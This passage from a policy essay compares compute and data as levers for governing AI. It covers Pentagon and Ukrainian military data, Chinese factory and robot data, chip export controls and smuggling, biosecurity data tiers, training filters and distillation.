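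Some of the adaptation concerns the model's behavior more than its skill. Biddle obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that called for "minimal refusal rates", meaning the model should rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that the final contract doesn't include the clause. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

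By September 2026, 3 million military and civilian staff had access to special versions of ChatGPT and Grok through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's secure AI platform, which already offered Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). The Pentagon was also replacing Anthropic's models on its classified networks after a dispute over limits on military use. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said about 90% of the work, including the targeting system Maven, had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

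The switch took only months, which suggests that most of the models' value to the military came from their general ability. If it had come mainly from training on military data, the Pentagon would have had to repeat that training with each new supplier. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leading developer can change every month. If the Pentagon's own data were decisive, it would have less reason to worry about which company was ahead.

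Limited access to tools seems to be a more immediate problem than a shortage of military data. One official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let that official build agents or connect the model to email. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with a shortage of hardware. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies did not budget enough in past years for facilities that can house the newest chips.

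### Training on classified data

Until 2026, models on classified networks could process secret documents but could not be trained on them. The Pentagon now plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train on classified material, according to The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review. A copy of the model would be trained on the secret data in an accredited data centre, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. It plans to test the method on unclassified data first.

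Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the resulting models would be separate versions for military use. If training on classified reports made a model reason better about other subjects, the improvement would stay in the Pentagon's copy, because a developer could not put those parameters into a public product without risking exposure of the secrets. The Pentagon could still test for this improvement by running ordinary benchmarks on its copy before and after the training.

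Ukraine's arrangement has a similar limit. It opened its data to allies in March 2026, and Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs in August. According to Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026), up to 12 British companies may train models inside the platform, but the data can't leave. Ukraine charges no fee, but its army receives licences to use the resulting technology, according to Charter 97's *Украина открыла Западу пять миллионов кадров с фронта для создания ИИ-оружия* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Weapons software is useful to a country at war, but it is a narrow return for the data.

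The UK government hopes that the partnership will eventually improve civilian services such as air traffic control and trains. Both involve tracking moving objects with sensors, so success there would be transfer to closely related tasks, as when Chinese firms reused police footage for retail software. The government's immediate plans are narrower. A defence source said that Britain was considering using the data to identify targets and support commanders' decisions (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). There is little public evidence that military data has improved a general model, though secrecy would hide some of it.

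### The argument from factories

Luong, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a more ambitious case for industrial data. Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and others adapt them. By the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 adapted versions. Small adapted models are cheap enough for everyday use in factories, and Luong cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that such models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as a leading model.

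Using a model in a factory produces data from cameras, machines and sensors. Engineers use the data to improve the model, which can then take on harder work and produce richer data. Luong argues that rivals can't match this data by scraping the web or generating synthetic data, and that the advantage grows with each cycle. China has more factories than any other country, so it should gain the most. The cycle needs few advanced chips, so US controls on chip exports do little to slow it.

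*The People's Republic of Data* (August 2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that leading developers have largely used up the open web, so public text no longer gives anyone much of an advantage. The scarce data is now in company records, private databases and machines. China has set up exchanges where firms can buy and sell data, and it lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets.

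This argument addresses two weaknesses of most private archives. A growing stock of factory data could become very large, and competitors without factories might have no good substitute. However, Luong's main evidence that the cycle works is modest. Cameras in one Guangdong factory helped AI improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This is only one round of improvement, and the claim that the advantage compounds depends on similar gains in later rounds.

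Scaling laws give a reason to expect those gains to shrink. With a data exponent of 0.1, about what Ardalani and colleagues found for predicting clicks, halving the loss that data can remove takes about a thousand times as much data. With the exponent for text, it takes about seven times as much. Nobody has published an exponent for a typical factory, but cameras filming the same production line every day will record many near-duplicate images.

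The models Luong favours are also specialised by design. A small model that inspects washing machines may give a manufacturer a valuable advantage without getting better at law or programming. Luong argues that small models may matter more to industry than the leading general ones, which is a claim about where AI will be profitable. If that is true, governments have a reason to care about industrial data whether or not it improves general models.

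### What the Commission concedes

The Commission acknowledges that much of China's data is poor. Datasets on local exchanges are often low in quality and duplicate one another, and 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023. China's data agency reported more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025. Qwen3's pretraining text would take up only 0.14 petabytes at about four bytes per token. The reported total is some 3,500 times larger, so a lack of volume does not explain Chinese developers' shortage of data.

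Private companies are also reluctant to share data because they regard their internal records as a competitive advantage and distrust state-run exchanges, especially since the government began cracking down on technology companies in 2020. Exchanges handled or registered about 20% of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021, but most sales are still private deals between two firms. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

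Financial markets offer another reason for doubt. Chinese companies began issuing securities backed by their data, but repayment relied mostly on other income. In June 2026 regulators stopped approving new ones, partly because of questionable lending standards. People in the industry said the data was unlikely to earn much money.

Firms' reluctance to share data is the most serious problem for the claim that China as a whole will gain a broad advantage. A carmaker can use its own records to improve its own inspection models, but the national stock that Luong describes exists only if thousands of firms pool their data. Some firms do share, such as the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier, but they have released open training datasets, which foreign competitors can use too.

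### Where robot data comes from

Robots are the best test of Luong's argument because they need physical data that the web mostly lacks. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report for the German research institute MERICS, explains that a robot learns from a combination of images, language, touch and spatial measurements. Such data is scarce, and companies have trouble sharing it because their machines and software differ.

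China installed more industrial robots over five years than all other countries combined, but most are fixed machines that do one job, such as sorting or assembly. They produce a lot of data about a few movements. Humanoid robots could produce more varied data, but China made only 12,800 of them in 2025, and they mostly did limited tasks in trials. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people.

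Companies and governments therefore pay people to produce much of the useful data. Workers in training centres wear headsets and guide robots through tasks such as folding clothes. *The Robotics Data Gap* (An, 2026) reports that China set up more than 40 government-backed centres in 2025, of which about 20 were fully operating. Each worker records fewer than 200 demonstrations a day, on equipment that costs $50,000 to $150,000. An runs a company that builds infrastructure for robot data and so has an interest in the subject.

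These centres seem cheap enough for competitors to build, which casts doubt on An's argument that whoever builds them first will gain a lead that is increasingly hard to copy. One centre in Sichuan province can record 3 million entries a year, which An compares to all of Open X-Embodiment, a public dataset from 22 institutions. If each entry is one demonstration, and each worker records 200 a day for 250 days a year, the centre needs 60 workers and $3 million to $9 million of equipment. Forty such centres would need $120 million to $360 million of equipment. Luong puts the 2025 capital spending of four American technology companies at $350 billion or more, about a thousand times the higher figure.

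Wages and buildings would add to the cost, and finding good tasks is probably harder than buying equipment. Still, a rich rival could copy this stock much more easily than it could copy a century of factory records. The centres are evidence that China is investing seriously in robot data, but only weak evidence that ordinary factory work produces such data as a by-product.

Chinese robot makers also use simulation. Unitree trains its robots in Nvidia's simulation software, and Galbot prefers synthetic data. According to An, however, simulations only multiply the data from real demonstrations, because nobody can simulate friction or sensor noise that they have never measured. This is a reason to collect some real data, but it doesn't show how much a company needs before simulation can supply the rest.

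### Transfer between robots, and from people to robots

Data from one kind of robot can improve models that control another, so the advantage a manufacturer gains from its data may extend beyond its own machines. In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled data from many kinds of robot arm and trained shared models on it. On robots with small datasets, the shared 35-million-parameter model had an average success rate 50% higher than the methods each laboratory had developed for its own robot. On robots with large datasets, that model did no better than one trained only on the robot's own data, but a shared 55-billion-parameter model did better.

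The researchers also tested a Google robot on skills that appeared in another robot's data but not in its own. The large model succeeded 27.3% of the time when trained only on the Google robot's data and 75.8% when trained on the pooled data. When the other robot's data was removed from the pool, the rate fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from that robot's data. The tests involved only robot arms doing tasks such as picking up and moving objects, so they don't show that data from arms helps a robot to walk.

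Human video can help too, though it records none of the forces that An considers essential. Researchers at the American company Physical Intelligence reported in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that adding video of people nearly doubled a robot model's performance in situations that only the human video covered. The benefit appeared only after the model had trained on sufficiently varied robot data. This favours organisations that already have such data, which can then replace some expensive demonstrations with cheap video.

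Together, these studies suggest that a large and varied stock of robot data could give its holder a broad advantage within physical work, including with new machines, objects and rooms. The evidence is stronger for pooled data than for private data, because the gains came from combining data that no single laboratory held.

General models are an alternative source of the same ability. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) took a model trained on web images and text and trained it to control a robot. The resulting model succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model without that pretraining. RT-2 reused the earlier model's robot demonstrations, so the gain did not come from extra robot data.

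That result is evidence that a country can build good robot models without having many robots. But a 38% failure rate would be far too high for an assembly line. Practical robots will probably need both a strong general model and a lot of physical data, which the developers of the strongest general models can buy or record.

### From physical skill to reasoning and language

Luong reports that many Chinese researchers consider physical data a likely route to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all mental tasks), as well as to better robots. Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that language models must interact with the physical world to understand how it works. China's draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for exploring robotics as a way to more general AI.

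Physical experience might improve some abilities that text teaches poorly, such as judging whether an object will fit or fall. A better grasp of space and cause could then help a model solve some engineering and science problems. But public video already shows many objects fitting and falling, so private factory data would help only if it taught something more.

In the designs Luong describes, a language model interprets the scene and breaks the task into steps, and the robot's experience then refines it. The general ability comes first, as in RT-2. If a robot performs better because it has a language model, that is evidence of transfer from language to physical work, but not of transfer in the other direction.

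Experiments that test language ability after robot training have mostly found losses. *ChatVLA* (2025) reports that training a vision-and-language model to control robots overwrote links between images and words it had learned earlier, making it much worse at answering questions about pictures. Training in stages, reintroducing ordinary image-and-text data, and giving the two kinds of task partly separate components reduced the damage. These remedies protect what the model already knew. To show a broad advantage, a factory's data would have to improve the model's language or reasoning more than the same amount of ordinary video would.

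## Controls on compute and controls on data

A governance lever is an input needed to build or run AI that a government can track, restrict or redirect to change what AI systems can do and who has them. A government that wants to hold back a rival can limit the rival's chips, its data or both. The usefulness of either lever depends partly on whether officials can see who has the input, count it and withhold it, and whether only a few suppliers control it. It also depends on whether the input's benefits transfer to general capability or stay within one domain.

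### The case for compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is practical to control. An AI supercomputer is hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts. Inspectors can count chips, and the speed of each type is known. Two developers can't use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

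Data is much harder to control because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does nothing about the copies. Sastry and colleagues compare the problem to the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. The table gives their ratings, including those for a finished model:

| Test | Compute | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials detect it? | High | Low | Low |
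| Can they exclude people from it? | High | Medium | Medium |
| Can they measure it? | High | Medium | Low |
| Do a few suppliers control it? | High | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the data column covers very different kinds of data. Web text has many sources and millions of copies, while data such as a hospital's notes or Ukraine's drone video has a single holder, who can refuse access as easily as a chip owner can, at least until a copy leaks. The low ratings therefore apply best to public data, from which models learn most of their general skills.

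Compute also affects general capability. The same chips can train a model for translation, programming or weapons design. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Because chips have so many uses, restricting them is useful to a government that wants to slow a rival's AI development in general. If the government is worried about a single ability, the drawback is that the restrictions also block a great deal of harmless work.

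Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits of controls on compute. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what is running inside it, and closer monitoring would threaten privacy and commercial secrets. Better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. Some narrow models with dangerous abilities, such as specialised military systems, need little compute. They recommend exempting small-scale compute, so the controls will miss such models by design.

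### The case for data

Most earlier work on data policy dealt with privacy, copyright and bias. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that governments could also use data to monitor and limit the specific dangerous abilities that models acquire as they grow. They concede that data is difficult to withhold, since many people can use it at once, copying is easy and computers can increasingly generate it. Of the 15 mechanisms they list, they develop five:

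- Data producers plant canary tokens, unique strings of characters, in their datasets. A model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on that data.
- Developers filter harmful material out of data for pretraining and later training.
- Developers and data vendors report what their datasets contain.
- Companies improve the security of datasets and of the programs that generate data.
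- Vendors check who their customers are.

These mechanisms mostly improve visibility, the test on which data does worst. None of them recovers data that a rival already has. Customer checks look the most useful against a foreign competitor, because some of the data is supplied as a commercial service. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

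*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that small models trained on good data can perform as well as larger ones, so rules aimed at the largest models leave loopholes and burden harmless systems. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, later warned that synthetic data could undermine controls on both data and compute.

Synthetic data weakens controls on data more than controls on compute when a developer generates the data itself. Withholding data from such a developer achieves little, but running a model to generate it takes chips, so withholding chips still slows the developer down. Synthetic data from someone else's model weakens compute controls more, because the developer benefits from computation it didn't have to do.

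### How transfer changes the choice

If a dataset gives only a narrow advantage, withholding it limits one ability, while competition in general capability still depends on compute, research and public data. The experiments that removed medical and viral protein data from training mostly support this, so a government could restrict such data without much harm to AI in general. But it should not expect the restriction to slow a rival's progress in programming.

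If the skills a model learns from a stock of data transfer broadly, chip controls alone leave a gap, because a rival with that data can reach a level of general capability that its own chips would not have allowed. Training on code transfers fairly broadly, but anyone can download code, so governments cannot restrict access to it. Officials need to know whether any stock transfers broadly, is exclusive and is within the government's reach. The outputs of the strongest models come closest to meeting all three conditions, since training other models on such outputs (distillation) has passed on much of the original model's skill in mathematics and programming.

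Whether the US government can control a dataset matters as much as whether training on it improves general capability. The government can restrict the sale of American patients' records but has no control over sensor readings from a factory in Guangdong, so neither compute controls nor data controls would do much about the cycle of improvement in factories that Luong describes.

### Chip export controls

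The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and this is the strongest control on either compute or data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits by renting chips in third countries.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms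 on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800, so a data centre can rent out roughly 760 before the requirement applies. At 40% of their top speed, 760 chips could repeat Chinchilla's training run in a little over three weeks. The same chips would need just over a year to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general model poses systemic risk. The threshold therefore stops Chinese firms from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model quickly, but still lets them rent plenty for fine-tuning. Data centres networked to work as one count together, though a customer could still rent from several unconnected ones.

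The rule also exempts commercial recommenders, the programs that choose which advertisements and videos to show people. Whatever the officials' reasons, the exemption fits the evidence that training on clicks improves little besides recommendation.

Physical chips also get past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the difference as a sign of smuggling. If the missing $3 billion was all spent on eight-H100 servers at around $300,000 each, it would have bought about 80,000 chips. In one well-connected cluster, they could perform 10^25 operations in four days. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for one large training run but still good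 for running models and experiments.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces other probable routes, including purchases by Chinese universities and an importer, already under American scrutiny, that brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. Seizures look small by comparison. Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips that the shipper had declared as electrical components (*Fortune*, 2026).

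Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nobody has established how many chips got through. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had no customers and almost no money when Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in 2023. Megaspeed then won a commitment from Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the company was formally Singaporean.

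The November rule closes that route, but McGuire points out that American law still lets suppliers sell chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. He expects Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would ban exports of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which Chinese chipmakers still rely on.

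The controls seem to exploit a real weakness. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. The controls' effect on capability is harder to judge because, although Chinese models come close to American ones, nobody knows how good they would be without the controls.

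### Training compute thresholds

Training thresholds don't restrict access to chips, but use the amount of compute that went into a model to determine which developers must test their models, report incidents or publish safety plans. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26.

These thresholds are a rough proxy for general capability and work badly for narrow abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to address this by setting a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The second was a thousand times lower because a model that learns only from sequences can be dangerous even when it is small. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but combining compute with the domain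 of the data remains a sensible design. The 760 rented chips would reach 10^23 operations in four days, so no export control on that scale would prevent such a model.

Distillation is the main weakness of compute thresholds. California counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. But if the developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the total leaves out the compute another company used to build the stronger model. Letting a model reason for longer can also raise its scores without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A threshold can therefore identify who reaches an ability first, but is much less useful for identifying who has it a year later.

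### Personal records and hazardous biology

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers to China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern". It applies to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. American companies may not sell such data to buyers in those countries. They may hire staff or suppliers there with access to most kinds of it if they follow set security measures.

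The rule is mainly meant to prevent spying and blackmail, and its limits are based on numbers of people instead of tokens. At 5,000 tokens each, 10,000 patients' records would total 50 million tokens. That is about a 200th of the 10-billion-token archive, which would itself have a negligible effect on a leading model. The evidence about medical data suggests that the rule would do little to limit a rival's general capability, but it could hinder models of disease in Americans or models that identify individuals from their habits.

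This kind of data gets out mostly through theft and resale. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of China's military with hacking the credit agency Equifax, which lost the records of nearly 150 million Americans. American sellers must forbid buyers in other countries from passing the data on, but they have few ways to check whether buyers comply.

Controls on biological data need finer distinctions, because most of the data is harmless and useful to medicine. A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 would sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover data such as experimental results linking changes in a virus to how easily it spreads. The US National Institutes of Health already has a simpler form of tiered access. In April 2025, it stopped giving researchers in countries of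 concern access to its restricted databases.

Transfer experiments support this data control better than any other, since Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that withholding viral data would do little harm to ordinary biology. But it would work best for data that scientists have not yet published. Viral sequences in public databases have already been copied widely, and laboratories in other countries can run their own experiments.

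A determined user may also need very little data to get around such controls. The developers of Evo 2, an open DNA model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 human viruses and recovered some of the missing predictive ability.

### Filtering before training

Filtering applies the same idea to a developer's own training data, and so far it is largely voluntary. The experiments on medicine and weapons knowledge found that its effect is narrow. It can't restrain a rival that wants the ability, because that rival won't filter. Filtering is more useful for open models, which anyone can download and alter, since a model that never learned something is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse.

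O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than models protected by later safety training could. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool would do. If a model can look things up, the protection from filtering therefore also depends on controlling what it can search.

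### Sharing search data by court order

Governments can also force a data holder to share. In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he ordered it to give certain rivals part of its search index and data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. Recipients must meet security standards and pose no risk to national security, so the order should not weaken the export rules. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the sharing during the appeal.

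This remedy could help rivals improve their search results. It would also help them build better general models if the benefits of training on click logs transferred broadly, but evidence from Kuaishou and other platforms suggests that they would gain little outside search. Even the gain within search may be modest, since Mehta's opinion describes a newer Google ranking model that gave better results than its predecessors after training on about a hundredth of the data.

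A leak under a sharing order exposes personal data. Search histories can identify a user even without a name, so Google must alter the data to protect privacy before handing it over. The more Google alters the data, the safer but less useful it becomes, particularly for rare queries, where a small search engine most needs help.

### Limits on harvesting model outputs

Model outputs are the only kind of data with good evidence of broad transfer, yet the rules on them are the least developed. As of October 2026, the US government had not issued a comprehensive policy or put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over distillation, which would restrict exports to that company (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to adopt it in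 *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A separate bipartisan bill would have the federal standards agency write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

For now, AI companies do most of the work of stopping others from harvesting their models' outputs. Anthropic, for example, has stopped users from editing a conversation's history, since such edits can draw out a model's reasoning. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, harvesters get around such measures by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that hide who is asking, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and buying access from a grey market of "transfer stations". When a company blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. The agencies also say that distillation makes frontier models much quicker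 and cheaper to develop. If so, each successful campaign partly offsets the chip controls.

American policy has conflicting goals here. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends penalizing illicit extraction, but it also wants the United States to build open models that can compete with Chinese ones on price. Rivals can train on the outputs of open models, so they will have less need for fake accounts as American open models improve.

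Export controls on models have also weakened. The November chip rule formally withdrew most of a January 2025 regulation that had added an export category for the weights of some advanced models.

### How quickly cheaper AI erodes compute controls

Controls on compute also have a weakness, because a given result takes less compute every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost fell to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

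When the cost of matching a score falls 13-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the money for running models can afford the same score after about 11 months. The decline slows with time. Two years after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls only 4.7-fold a year, and a rival with a tenth of the money then needs about 18 months. Other estimates of the annual decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

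These figures overstate the damage to export controls in some ways. They measure the price of running a model, which includes profit margins and subsidies, and they leave out the cost of training it. The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance seems to fall more slowly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would offset a tenfold cut in compute in a little over two years. A rival gains only if it learns those methods, though open models and published papers spread many of them.

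More importantly, the leading developers benefit from the same improvements. A rival with a tenth of the chips may reach today's scores next year, but the leaders will have advanced further by then. Chip controls can therefore maintain a lead for as long as they hold. They are poor at keeping a given dangerous ability from a rival, because the compute it needs will eventually fall below any limit. Withholding data has an advantage here, since cheaper computing does not supply missing experimental results.

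### Denying 10 billion tokens, or cutting compute tenfold

Suppose a rival plans a training run the size of Chinchilla's, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. A government can either keep 10 billion tokens on a hazardous subject out of the rival's training data or cut the rival's compute tenfold.

With a tenth of the compute, the rival would shrink the model and the data by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 22 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' law with the corrected constants, its general loss would rise from 1.974 to 2.053. That increase is three times the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. Denying the rival the 10 billion tokens removes 0.7% of its data. Even if the rival doesn't replace them, its general loss would rise by 0.0002, about a 400th of the increase from the compute cut.

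In the hazardous domain the order reverses. The compute cut sets the rival back tenfold there, as it does everywhere. Rathi and Radford's document filter set their largest models back about 30-fold in medicine:

| Measure | General loss | Compute an unrestricted model would need to match it in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.974 | All of it |
| Compute cut tenfold | 2.053 | A tenth |
| 10 billion tokens denied | 1.974 | About a thirtieth |

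The last figure is the least certain. The slowdown grew with model size, so it might be larger at 70 billion parameters. But medicine made up 18% of the documents in that experiment, and the hazardous subject here makes up a far smaller share.

It also assumes that none of the data gets through. Marosi and Antal's formula for partial removal, with the ratio they measured at the end of training, gives a rough estimate of a leak's effect. For a skill at which a model trained on all the examples succeeds 90% of the time, the rival's model would succeed about 11% of the time with no examples, 18% if 1% of them (100 million tokens) leaked, and 50% if 10% leaked. The formula comes from chess, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held up better than this against 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Still, a control that blocks 90% of the data may remove much less than 90% of the ability.

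Cutting compute helps a little with such leaks, because larger models get more from scarce data. By Hernandez and colleagues' formula, pretraining a model with 22 billion parameters is worth about a third less target data than pretraining one with 70 billion. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models used to derive the formula, but it is a reason to use both controls against a rival that might obtain part of a hazardous archive.

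The result changes if the 10 billion tokens are worked solutions from a stronger model. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make 10 million solutions, about 12 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities to smaller models. Withholding these solutions would hold back the rival's mathematics and programming, while the compute limit would hardly matter. One training pass by a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, which the 760 chips that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without needing a licence could finish in under two hours.
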